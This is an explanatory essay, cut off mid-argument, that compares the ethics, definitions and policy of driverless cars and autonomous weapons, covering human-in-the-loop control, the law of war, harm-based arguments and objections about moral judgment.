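# Which AI should act on its own and which should stay under human control: driverless cars and autonomous weapons

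## What the two machines do and why they are judged differently

A driverless car does all the driving within set conditions and needs nobody to watch or take over. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. People also hand over decisions to other machines, such as trading software and surgical robots. Philosophers and lawyers often compare driverless cars and autonomous weapons in particular because both move through the physical world, classify what they encounter there, and can kill a person whom no human singled out.

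Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, observed that many people have a strong moral aversion to autonomous weapons but not to driverless cars, which many of them expect to do great good. They warned that any account that condemns the weapons for deciding on their own is liable to condemn the cars too. They granted that the philosophical arguments against the weapons often look weak, and developed their own objection, about whether a machine can act for the right reasons. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, instead argued that the difference in attitudes is a double standard and that almost every argument against the weapons also applies to the cars.

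Many people find a machine that kills people grotesque. Yet Skerker, Purves and Jenkins admit in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics of autonomous weapons have struggled to explain why it should be morally different for a soldier to be killed by a machine than by another soldier.

American policy also treats the two machines differently. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares the Pentagon's policy with that of the Department of Transportation. Since 2012 the Pentagon has asked that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In guidance from 2018, the Department of Transportation stopped assuming that a vehicle needs a human driver.

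### From sensor to action

Both machines repeatedly sense their surroundings, classify what the sensors pick up, predict what will happen next, choose a response and carry it out. Military writers describe a similar cycle as "observe, orient, decide, act". Firlej and Taeihagh use it as a rough gauge of autonomy, rating a machine as more autonomous if it completes more of the cycle without a person.

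When a driverless car comes up behind a cyclist, its cameras, radar and laser scanners detect a shape and measure its speed. Software labels the shape a cyclist and estimates that she will swing out to pass a parked van. A planning program compares several paths and selects one that slows the car, and the brakes engage. This cycle repeats many times a second.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 showed how much depends on classification. An Uber test car, with a safety driver aboard, detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road about six seconds before it hit her. Wheeler's *Autonomy*, drawing on the federal investigators' preliminary report, recounts that the software labelled her an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. About a second before impact, it computed that the car had to brake hard, but it could not trigger emergency braking. Uber had disabled that function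 before the drive because its engineers feared that false alarms would make the car behave erratically, and it had also switched off the carmaker's own emergency system.

The weapon's cycle looks much the same in outline. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. If it is built to destroy air-defence radars, its receiver picks up a radar pulse, and its software compares the pulse with a stored library of enemy radar signals. The software then estimates where the source is and whether it is moving, and selects it as the target, and the munition dives. None of this strictly requires AI, because a sensor and a stored description of the target are enough. The Turkish news outlet Anews also reports, in its account of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, that not all of them rely on artificial intelligence.

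In both fields, developers who use AI rely on deep learning networks, programs that learn categories from large numbers of examples. These networks can fail in odd ways. Wheeler cites an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues on a network that had learned to tell pictures of cars from other pictures. When the researchers changed the car pictures too slightly for a human eye to notice, the network stopped recognising the cars. An enemy in war has far more reason to exploit such a weakness than other road users do.

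People still take part in both cycles, but they do so early. The company that runs the car decides the streets, speeds and weather in which it may drive, and its engineers decide how much room it leaves a cyclist. The passenger then names a destination, and someone starts the ride. For the munition, engineers store the signals that count as a target, a commander decides on the mission, planners set an area and a time window, and an operator launches it.

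A passenger gives a driverless car a specific destination and lets it choose the route, whereas an operator gives an autonomous weapon a description of a target and lets it select what fits. The operator therefore may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where, as Anews notes. Although the passenger also cannot know which pedestrians the car will meet, the passenger does not send the car to find them.

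Neither machine has purposes of its own. In Wheeler's view, driverless cars and autonomous weapons have a milder kind of autonomy than an imagined superintelligence, which would generate its own goals, because people only cede a good deal of control to them within their domains. He thinks people must cede this control for the machines to be of any use. A car that needed a person's approval before it categorised an object or acted would not be driving itself, and its owner would lose the benefits.

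### Levels, operating conditions and the loop

SAE International, the engineering body once named the Society of Automotive Engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving and watches |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the whole time and remains the driver |
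| 3 | Drives within its operating conditions and asks for help when it reaches their edge | May stop watching, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives within its operating conditions and brings itself to a safe stop if something fails | Nothing, and need not be in the car |
| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a competent human could | Nothing |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 2 car may stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead for an hour, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver. The driverless car in the puzzle is a Level 4 car. A level describes the feature in use, not the vehicle, so one car can run at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in a car park.

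A Level 4 car is driverless only within what engineers call its "operational design domain", the places, speeds, weather and times for which its makers designed and approved it. A robotaxi might be approved to drive throughout a warm city but not in a snowstorm. Weapons have similar limits on range, area and flying time, but armed forces share no scale for them comparable to the SAE's.

Writers on weapons mostly use a coarser vocabulary, which places a person in, on or out of "the loop". A person in the loop must approve each action. A person on the loop can watch and veto, but the machine goes ahead unless somebody stops it. When people are out of the loop, the machine acts with nobody approving its actions or watching to veto them. The terms fit cars fairly well. A driver is in the loop when the car suggests a lane change and waits for her to confirm it. She is on the loop in ordinary Level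 2 driving and out of it in a Level 4 car. Level 3 fits badly, since the person need not watch but has to be ready to take over.

Dombrovszki's example of a weapon with a person in the loop is a bomb released from an aircraft. He classifies two existing systems as having a person on the loop: the Phalanx, a warship gun that tracks and shoots down incoming missiles, and the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition.

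These labels show a person's place in the process but little about how hard that person is thinking. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation to the UN talks on this point. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike the system recommends has control over every step but exercises hardly any judgment. That is one reason American officials have preferred the word "judgment" to "control".

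The labels also matter politically. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons did not contain the phrase "human in the loop", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank analysis that predates the current text. The phrase has since appeared in an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine, which describes current practice as "human in the loop" and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That would be a move from "human in the loop" to "human on the loop". Asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

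### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most discussions start from the definition in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in American weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". "Engage" here means "attack". The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes no practical difference.

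The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can select and attack targets without her. It therefore covers a Phalanx firing by itself while a sailor watches. Dombrovszki uses the term only for weapons with humans entirely out of the loop, which he thought in 2021 nobody had yet developed. Two people may therefore disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist simply because they define the term differently.

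A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon, although newspapers often confuse the two. The drone has nobody aboard, but a person flies it from a distance and can keep every decision about whom to attack and when.

A targeting aid is software that proposes targets for a person to approve or reject. It isn't an autonomous weapon, however much of the work it does. The Department of Defense uses the term "semi-autonomous" for a weapon meant to attack only what an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator picks, time the shot and home in on the target, but the operator must decide which targets to attack.

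Whether a weapon is autonomous then depends on what it means to select a target. The Department of Defense counts an operator as selecting a target if she chooses one object or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not if she chooses only a type of target. If an officer picks out the column of tanks now crossing a bridge and fires missiles that home in on it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If she sends a weapon into a valley to destroy any tank of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous, even if it destroys the same tanks. The distinction is again between a particular thing and a description. It is probably the most useful distinction anyone has drawn on the subject, though it leaves open how large a formation can grow before choosing it amounts to choosing a type of target.

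Autonomy is therefore a property of a machine's individual functions, not of the whole machine. Firlej and Taeihagh list four functions in a weapon: movement, navigation, targeting and the trigger. A precision-guided missile moves, detonates and sometimes navigates on its own, but a person chooses its target. The SGR-1, a South Korean sentry gun, stands still and uses motion detectors to pick out targets by itself, but its trigger is not autonomous. Because the two weapons automate different functions, neither can usefully be called "more autonomous" overall. Objections to autonomous weapons concern targeting and the trigger, and hardly anyone minds a missile that steers itself.

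The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that states have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons for their international talks. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the American definitions need updating but not an overhaul.

### Two rules with no counterpart on the road

The law of war binds whoever uses a weapon, autonomous or not, and two of its rules come up constantly in this debate.

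Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at military targets. A soldier firing from a trench is a lawful target, but he stops being one as soon as he drops his rifle and raises his hands, even though he is still in the same uniform and the same trench. Dombrovszki lists other hard cases, among them guerrillas without uniforms and civilians who lose their protection by joining the fighting. He grants that a battlefield is full of camouflage and deception, whereas road users mostly want others to understand them. But he holds that this does not affect distinction, because everyone has an interest in a clear line between fighters and civilians. That claim is hard to reconcile with his own example of guerrillas, who benefit from blurring the line.

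Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm an attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military gain. It does not require using as little force as possible. Suppose a sniper is firing from a block of flats with forty families inside. He is a lawful target, but destroying the building with a bomb to kill him would be unlawful. If the building were empty, the same attack might be lawful. The law gives no formula for weighing lives against military gain, and the gain depends on what the commander is trying to do that day.

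Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that such weighing needs a human sense of context that machines lack. Dombrovszki answers that it is a computational task that machines do better than people, though he admits that he is speculating. His answer fits half of the task, since software can estimate how far a blast will reach and how many people are likely to be at home. But a sensor cannot detect what the sniper's death is worth to the campaign, so a person has to supply that value beforehand or the machine's figure will be a guess.

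Attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians. A driverless car must make difficult judgments too, but traffic law does not require it to determine whom it may kill.

### Criteria for sorting the cases

If it is right to treat the two machines differently, some difference between them must justify it, and that difference should also help us judge other uses of AI. Seven candidates recur in the arguments of philosophers, lawyers, engineers and campaigners, though no one author proposes them all.

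- Purpose: is harm to people the machine's job, or a failure at its job?
- Measured performance: does the machine do less harm than the people it replaces?
- Predictability of the setting: how closely will the situations it meets resemble the ones its makers tested?
- Consent and benefit: did the people exposed to the risk accept it, and do they gain anything from it?
- Answerability: is there somebody who can fairly take the blame when it does wrong?
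- Reversibility: can anyone stop it, or undo what it did, before the harm is final?
- Scale: how many copies can act at once, and can one error run through them all?

The clearest difference between the two machines is their purpose. Killing someone is a failure for a driverless car but can be the intended result for an autonomous weapon. Wheeler points out that such a weapon would routinely decide whether to take lives, not only in emergencies. Consent is a weaker distinction than it seems, because a car's passengers agreed to the ride but the pedestrians it might hit did not.

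Novelty is not among the seven, although it probably accounts for some of the unease. Both machines are new, so novelty cannot explain why people should welcome one and reject the other. If anything, the weapon is older. The US Navy put the Phalanx to sea in 1980, while Waymo, Google's sister company, did not open rides with nobody at the wheel to the general public in Phoenix until 2020. People have reason to be cautious about a new machine because nobody yet knows how it will behave, but that reason applies to the car as much as to the weapon, and it weakens as each machine's record grows.

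## The view that cars and weapons should pass the same test of harm

The simplest way to treat driverless cars and autonomous weapons alike is to compare each with the person it would replace. People may use the machine if it does less harm than that person, but not if it does more. Suppose a drunk driver runs over one man and a frightened soldier shoots another at a checkpoint. Both men die because a person failed at a dangerous task. Anyone who welcomes software that would have saved the first man needs a good reason to ban software that would have saved the second.

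This rule's strength is that it counts the people who die when humans stay in control. If drivers or soldiers kill more people than a machine would, banning the machine leads to more deaths, though nobody can name the victims in advance. Because the rule compares machines with real people, a machine does not have to be perfect to pass. *Think Before You Pledge Not to Build Military AI*, an opinion article on the military news site Defense One, applies this reasoning to both cars and weapons. An autonomous drone will eventually attack the wrong target, much as a driverless car will eventually hit a wall, and the article recommends judging both by their "net value".

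### How much better than a driver a car must be

Engineers promise that driverless cars will save lives. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, the philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017) take that promise further than most engineers do. They argue that it is unethical to sell driverless cars as long as the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, and that it should be illegal for people to drive once the cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do.

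The main premise is that people may have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to endanger others who have not agreed to it. The public already accepts this about drunk driving and, increasingly, about smoking near other people. By this reasoning, a sober woman who drives when a safer machine could drive her is like a drunk driver, because she unnecessarily puts everyone around her in extra danger.

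Sparrow and Howard expected lawsuits to push the law toward banning human driving. An injured pedestrian could sue the driver for negligence because the driver chose to drive when the car could have done it better. Victims could also sue the manufacturer for letting people drive at all. But owners keep their cars for about a decade, and some are attached to driving, so Sparrow and Howard thought governments would apply a ban first to new cars, or to cars that can already drive themselves.

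One objection is that speed limiters would also save many lives, yet the public has not demanded them. Sparrow and Howard answer that a limiter takes something away from the driver, while a driverless car frees her from a chore. They may be right about how the public will react, but the objection remains. Societies knowingly tolerate much avoidable risk to third parties, and someone who defends that tolerance could defend human driving in the same way.

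It also matters which human drivers the car is compared with. A small group of young or reckless drivers causes most fatal crashes, so a car could be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers. A careful driver who switched to such a car would face slightly more risk so that other people could face less. Consequentialists, who judge a policy by its overall results, would accept this trade. Followers of Kant, who stress what we owe to each individual, might wait until the car was safer than most drivers or even the best one. Sparrow and Howard side with the consequentialists on public policy, and they expect engineers to close the gap quickly.

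The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel that the German transport minister appointed, set a similar threshold. It held that the state may license automated driving only if the technology is expected to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". In its view, if the balance is positive, the risks that engineers cannot remove are no reason to keep the cars off the road.

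The commission thought that introducing the technology "may be" a moral duty where it can prevent harm, but it did not conclude that governments should ban human driving. It called a legal obligation to use fully automated transport "ethically questionable" if it meant submitting to technological imperatives. iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, summarised the findings less cautiously, calling automated driving an "ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents.

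The commission also limited how a car may reduce harm. Programmers may aim to reduce the number of injuries in general, but they may not choose victims by age or sex, or offset one victim against another. People who create the risk by travelling must not sacrifice uninvolved people. A car that saved many passengers by steering into a few bystanders would therefore be unacceptable even if total deaths fell. Under the German rule, then, a car must pass the comparison with human drivers and also meet these other conditions.

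A car that is only slightly better than a driver meets that condition. In *The Enemy of Good*, which RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves studied whether such a car should go on sale at once. They modelled 500 possible futures for American roads. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators insist on near perfection, so the cars arrive only in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070, about half a million fewer.

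In the model, early sales saved more lives over the long run in all 500 futures. Nearly all of those lives come from later improvements to the cars and from their wider use, rather than from the initial 10% advantage. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had driven 5% of the miles that year, they would have prevented about 185 of those deaths. RAND explains that its model does not predict how much the cars will improve or how widely they will spread. Users supply their own assumptions, and the model calculates the resulting deaths.

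The argument for early sales therefore depends on the cars continuing to improve, and improving faster the more they are driven. Both assumptions are plausible, since the software learns largely from experience. Kalra herself warned that a bad crash could cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry, and she thought the right time to start selling was probably somewhere between "better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND disclosed that her husband was a co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and said that he had no influence on the report.

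### Soldiers as the standard for weapons

The best-known argument of this kind for weapons comes from Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he claimed that a robot could obey the law of war better than soldiers do, but not that it could behave perfectly in war.

A soldier who sees a man reach under his coat may shoot because he could be killed if he waits. A robot isn't alive, so its commander can let it hold fire until the threat is certain. It also feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Under stress, people tend to fit new information to what they already expect, which Arkin thinks contributed to the USS Vincennes crew shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He adds that robots could combine information from more sensors in less time, and that soldiers might behave better if a robot beside them could report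 their crimes.

Arkin supports his low opinion of soldiers with a 2006 Surgeon General's Office survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Angry respondents were twice as likely to behave unethically.

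These figures are grim, but they aren't quite the comparison Arkin needs. In the survey, "mistreating" meant hitting or kicking people or needlessly damaging their property. Troops do such things on patrols and house searches, but a loitering munition would replace a pilot or a gun crew, so the fair comparison is with how often their strikes hit civilians.

Emotions can also save lives. Arkin cites Second World War interviews with 400 American soldiers, in which only 15% had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the chance. He uses these figures to show how hard it is to train people to fight, though historians have since disputed them. But if many soldiers do hesitate to kill, their hesitation must sometimes spare someone, and a robot would not hesitate out of emotion.

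Arkin is more cautious about the machines than his critics sometimes suggest. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he described his own work, which the US Army partly funded, as "baby-steps" tested only in simulation. He expected robots to outperform soldiers in narrow situations in wars between states, but not soon, and he did not propose them for the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time. He thought there might be a moral duty to use the robots if they did succeed, but he supported a moratorium until they met international standards.

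Arkin therefore wants proof before use, as the German commission does. He does not argue, as RAND does, for deploying a machine early so that it can learn. That argument would be much harder to make for weapons, because the machine's early mistakes would harm civilians in a war zone who might never benefit from the later improvement.

Arkin is mainly concerned with civilians, while the philosopher Bradley Strawser starts with the people a commander sends into danger. Under his principle of unnecessary risk, someone who orders another person to do a justified task must not, other things being equal, expose that person to deadly risks the task does not require. If a bomb-disposal robot can defuse a mine as well as a soldier can, it is wrong to send the soldier.

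Strawser developed the principle to defend remotely piloted drones. He saw them as the latest step in a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe", according to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014). A 2015 opinion article, part of which HotAir reposted as *Robot weapons*, extends the principle to autonomous weapons. It compares them with driverless cars and concludes that commanders are morally obliged to use an AI weapon if it can do a dangerous job in place of a person.

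This extension is too hasty, because the pilot of a remote drone is already out of danger, and making the drone autonomous does not protect her any further. The principle supports autonomy only where remote control fails, for example because the enemy jams the radio link or because a submarine must keep silent to avoid detection. Arkin's point about self-preservation has the same limit, since a remote pilot can also wait without endangering herself. Strawser adds that protecting soldiers must not "interfere with the agent's ability to act justly". He later co-wrote the objection that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons, so he evidently did not think his principle settled the matter.

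Protecting soldiers can also conflict with protecting civilians. A weapon might save ten soldiers and kill eight more bystanders, and a simple count of deaths would favour it. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons without adding up harms. They argue that the crucial question is whether the technology redistributes risk fairly, and that some weapons will. The same problem arises with a car that protects its passengers at the expense of cyclists. Sparrow and Howard avoid it by comparing the risk to third parties rather than the total risk.

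### The charge of a double standard

Dombrovszki concludes from the double standard only that people should accept both driverless cars and autonomous weapons or reject both, unless the two differ in a morally relevant way. He does not try to prove that autonomous weapons would reduce harm. He replies to several objections, including that the weapons make wars easier to start, that nobody can be held responsible for their mistakes, and that they cannot act for the right reasons. His replies about malfunction and the law of war are the most directly relevant to harm.

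Critics fear that an autonomous weapon could malfunction, or that an enemy could hack or steal it. Dombrovszki answers that the same could happen to cars, medical systems and whole "smart cities", yet few people want to stop developing those. He even thinks the weapons would be safer, because they would operate "in militarized zones only" and would not carry weapons of mass destruction. A faulty weapon would probably harm only combatants, whereas a faulty car could drive into a crowd.

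He is right that hacking is a problem for both. The German commission held that automated driving is justifiable only if conceivable attacks would not do enough harm to permanently destroy public confidence in road transport. But his claim about militarized zones is much weaker, because civilians can remain in a zone after fighting starts. In the battle to retake Mosul from the Islamic State, Iraqi and American forces fought block by block for months among civilians, using artillery and heavy bombs. Defense One expects this kind of urban fighting to become more common.

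Defense One nevertheless uses Mosul to argue for autonomous weapons. It describes a hypothetical swarm of small drones that searches a building for rooms with armed men and no women or children, then sets off a charge about as powerful as a large grenade. This could be better than shelling the building, although the swarm would have to tell fighters from armed civilians. But this defence cannot also rely on Dombrovszki's empty battlefield, where a malfunction would harm few civilians but a more careful weapon would also have few to save. Where there are many civilians, the weapon might save lives, but a malfunction could be a disaster.

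In his second reply, on distinction and proportionality, Dombrovszki doubts that telling fighters from civilians is harder than driving through a large city. A car has to interpret a police officer's hand signals, predict the actions of drivers who break the rules, and cope with roadworks and with pedestrians in unexpected places. It may also have to decide whether to exceed the speed limit by 10% to keep up with traffic. Weapons, meanwhile, could combine several sensors, analyse behaviour, and operate only in certain places and at certain times.

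City traffic is harder than it looks, and the people in it don't always cooperate. Sparrow and Howard expect drivers to cut in front of driverless cars, and pedestrians to step out in front of them, once they learn that the cars always give way. But these people still rely on the car to see them, whereas an enemy hides. He also has a reason to change his disguise as armies improve their sensors, while a cyclist has no reason to make herself harder to recognise as cars improve theirs.

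The two tasks also differ in what the machine must identify. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) points out that a weapon must first distinguish an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Even then, the man holding the rifle may not be a combatant, since in many places men carry weapons as a matter of honour. Similarly, a tank may be an old one placed in a playground for children to climb on. Whether someone is a lawful target often depends on facts about the conflict that cameras cannot detect. A car mostly has to detect where people are and predict where they are going, without establishing which side they are on.

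In uncertain situations, a driverless car can usually slow down or stop. A weapon can hold its fire, which gives Arkin hope. But an enemy who learned that the weapon always held its fire when there was doubt would try to create doubt, perhaps by staying close to civilians. The army would then be tempted to lower the level of certainty required to fire, and civilians would lose some of the benefit.

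Dombrovszki concedes that only experience can show whether either machine reduces harm. This makes the double standard harder to prove than he suggests. People should hold both machines to the same test before they know the results, but if cars then pass and weapons fail, it would be fair to allow the cars and ban the weapons.

### Harm per use and number of uses

Most versions of the test compare a person and a machine doing the same job once. Arkin, for example, wants robots to outperform soldiers "under comparable circumstances". But if a machine makes a job safer, people may do that job more often, so total harm could rise even if each use causes less harm.

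Suppose that an air force carries out 100 strikes a year and kills 50 civilians. It then buys an autonomous weapon that kills 40% fewer civilians per strike, or 30 per 100 strikes. The new weapon is cheap and puts no pilot in danger, so commanders order 200 strikes a year. The strikes now kill 60 civilians a year, 20% more than before, even though the weapon passes the test of harm when measured per strike.

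The same calculation works for cars. In this table, 100 is the level when people do the job, and the last two rows assume that machines drive every mile.

| Case | Harm per use | Number of uses | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the job | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weapon 40% safer, twice the strikes | 60 | 200 | 120 |
| Car 10% safer, 14% more miles | 90 | 114 | 103 |
| Car 90% safer, 14% more miles | 10 | 114 | 11 |

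Harper and colleagues, whom Sparrow and Howard cite, estimated that cars would travel up to 14% more miles if they could carry people without licences, the elderly and people with disabilities. The estimate does not include extra deliveries or longer commutes by people who can work or sleep on the way. Better public transport could add miles too, because if people switched from private cars to driverless minibuses, some would switch back once the roads were emptier. The U.S. Department of Transportation has also named extra vehicle-miles as a significant concern.

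Nobody yet knows how large the effect will be. Waymo's driverless miles in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, according to company figures reported by IIHS, the American insurers' road-safety institute. These figures don't show how many of the trips people would otherwise have made in an ordinary car.

Cheaper travel could therefore cancel the benefit of a car that was only slightly safer than a human driver. A car that is 10% safer stops reducing deaths once people travel about 11% more. With a car that is 90% safer, people would have to travel ten times as far, which is implausible. A weapon that is 40% safer per strike stops reducing deaths once the number of strikes rises by about 67%, and an air force at war could exceed that within weeks.

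Extra use can do good. The extra car journeys would include those of a blind man who can now visit his sister on his own. Extra strikes may shorten a war or stop an attack, and ten small drone strikes may do less damage than the one artillery barrage they replace. It is therefore better to compare the total harm an army does with and without the weapon, because counting each explosion as a separate use would be misleading. But unlike the blind man, the civilians under the extra strikes have no say in them and may gain nothing.

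### Accepting the test for cars but not for weapons

Sparrow's two papers show that someone can accept the test for cars and reject it for weapons. With Howard, he argues that governments should generally think like utilitarians about public health and may ban human driving on that basis. But in his paper on weapons, he supports banning autonomous ones.

He grants that a weapon might identify targets reliably in a narrow setting, though he thinks its use against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. He disagrees with Arkin about whether doing better than soldiers would be enough. He thinks Arkin's standard relies on a controversial, "essentially consequentialist" view of morality, and that using even an accurate weapon would fail to respect the humanity of the enemies it killed.

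These positions are consistent if less harm is necessary for both machines but sufficient only for cars. Every death on the road counts against the car, so a count of deaths covers most of what people want to know about its safety. Arkin's test for weapons counts dead civilians but not the enemy soldiers the weapon kills on purpose. Dombrovszki also leaves out these soldiers when he compares the two machines, because just war theory treats them as legitimate targets. Sparrow's objection is about those soldiers, so a more accurate weapon would not answer it.

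## The view that choosing to kill must stay with a person

Sparrow's worry about enemy soldiers is part of a wider view that a machine should not choose whom to kill, even if it would choose well. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, claims that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line". Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a post on a philosophy blog, examines whether that claim is true. People who hold this view can welcome driverless cars without contradicting themselves. They think a person should decide on any intended death, and cars, unlike weapons, are not designed to kill.

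Philosophers call this kind of objection "deontological". As Skerker and colleagues use the word, such an objection counts against autonomous weapons even if they would win a just war with the fewest possible casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and the army's own troops.

### Intended and foreseen harm

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, defines a weapon as something specifically designed to inflict harm. Someone can stab you with a butter knife, and a car can kill as surely as a missile can, but neither was designed for that purpose.

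The usual explanation of why the designer's purpose should matter to the person who dies relies on an old distinction between intending harm and merely foreseeing it. Leveringhaus illustrates it with two bombers. Tim bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering. Tom bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill some civilians who live nearby. Even if the same number of civilians die, only Tim needs their deaths for his plan to work. Tom could destroy the factory just as well if the houses around it were empty. In Kant's terms, Tim uses the civilians merely as a means to his end.

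The rule behind these cases is the doctrine of double effect. In the version Leveringhaus takes from the political theorist Michael Walzer, an attacker may cause civilian deaths only if he does not intend them or use them as a means. The attack must also be proportionate and carried out with due care.

A company that puts thousands of driverless cars on the road can foresee that one of them will eventually kill somebody. It is in Tom's position, because its service would work even better if nobody died. The company still owes due care, and a firm that switched off emergency braking, as Uber did before the Tempe crash, would struggle to show that it had taken such care. Unlike the company, an army that sends a weapon to kill enemy soldiers wants people dead.

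Autonomous weapons fall on both sides of this distinction. The Phalanx shoots at missiles, and radar-seeking munitions are meant to destroy equipment. Leveringhaus points out that any weapon can kill as an intended effect or as a side effect. He doubts that a machine could reliably tell whether an individual is a combatant, so he expects armies to aim autonomous weapons at tanks, submarines and radar stations. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers the ethical concerns most acute when a weapon targets people directly.

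Tanks have crews, though, and few people would call the crews' deaths a side effect in a battle where every tank has four people inside. Under the strict test they are a side effect, because the army would be just as satisfied to destroy empty tanks. The purpose criterion is clearest for a weapon that hunts people or one that stops incoming missiles, but it gives an uncertain answer for many weapons between those extremes.

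A weapon's purpose is also not enough by itself to condemn it. A rifle has the same purpose as an autonomous weapon, and under the ethics of war, soldiers may intentionally kill enemy soldiers. Critics therefore need another premise, that a person must choose the victim of any intentional killing. Most philosophical work on this view tries to establish that premise.

### Moral judgment and written rules

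Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that would spare driverless cars and would not depend on faults that engineers might fix. They offer two arguments. Philosophical Disquisitions sets out the first like this:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if people can codify moral judgment, that is, reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. People cannot codify moral judgment.
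3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

The conclusion that armies should not use autonomous weapons also depends on the premise that whoever makes lethal decisions in war must be capable of moral judgment.

The second premise comes from the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Suppose a programmer writes a rule to spare any soldier who drops his rifle. One soldier drops his rifle to pick up a grenade, so the programmer adds an exception. Another does the same, but to throw the grenade away from some children, so the programmer has to add an exception to the first one. A sensible person handles all these cases without a list. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgment depends on general principles at all.

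Purves and colleagues also cite followers of Kant, and even utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill, who accepted that rules of conduct always need exceptions. They leave open what a machine would need to judge well. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or an ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together. They doubt that a computer could have any of these, drawing on Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that step-by-step instructions cannot reproduce the unspoken knowledge people use to make decisions.

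The first premise is the easier one to attack. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that a machine could infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases, without anyone writing them down. It also mentions copying the workings of a human brain into a computer, which is a much more distant prospect. The machine-learning objection has become stronger since 2015, because engineers now build most perception software that way. A car's software can recognise cyclists without being given a complete definition of one. Moral judgment may be too different from recognising cyclists for the same method to work, but the lack of a written list of principles does not prove that.

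Purves and colleagues admit that they could be wrong about morality or machines, but say that if they are right, their objection applies to every future machine too, so it does not depend on the current state of technology. This describes their claim fairly but does not make it more likely to be true, and a government deciding whether to ban a weapon would want to know how likely it is.

A more practical objection is that even if they are right, a machine with no moral judgment might make so few empirical and practical mistakes that it would still do better overall than a soldier. Purves and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of mistake from moral ones. A soldier makes an empirical mistake when he takes a camera for a gun, a practical mistake when he fires a second too late, and a moral mistake when he sees the facts correctly but gives them the wrong weight.

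Philosophical Disquisitions compares a hypothetical soldier with a machine. The soldier has sound moral judgment but is slow, often misreads the scene, and selects the wrong target 20% of the time. A machine with no moral judgment selects the wrong target 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, using the soldier instead of the machine would mean 15 more wrongful attacks. It would be hard to justify these to the victims' families by saying that the soldier's judgment was sound. Purves and colleagues concede some of this, and their answer depends on their second argument.

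### Killing for the right reasons

The second argument does not require the machine to make bad choices. It can be put in six steps:

1. Whoever decides whom to kill in war must decide for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one needs mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.
3. An autonomous weapon has no such states.
4. Therefore, it cannot act for the right reasons.
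5. An autonomous weapon decides whom to kill.
6. Therefore, there is always a moral reason against letting it do so.

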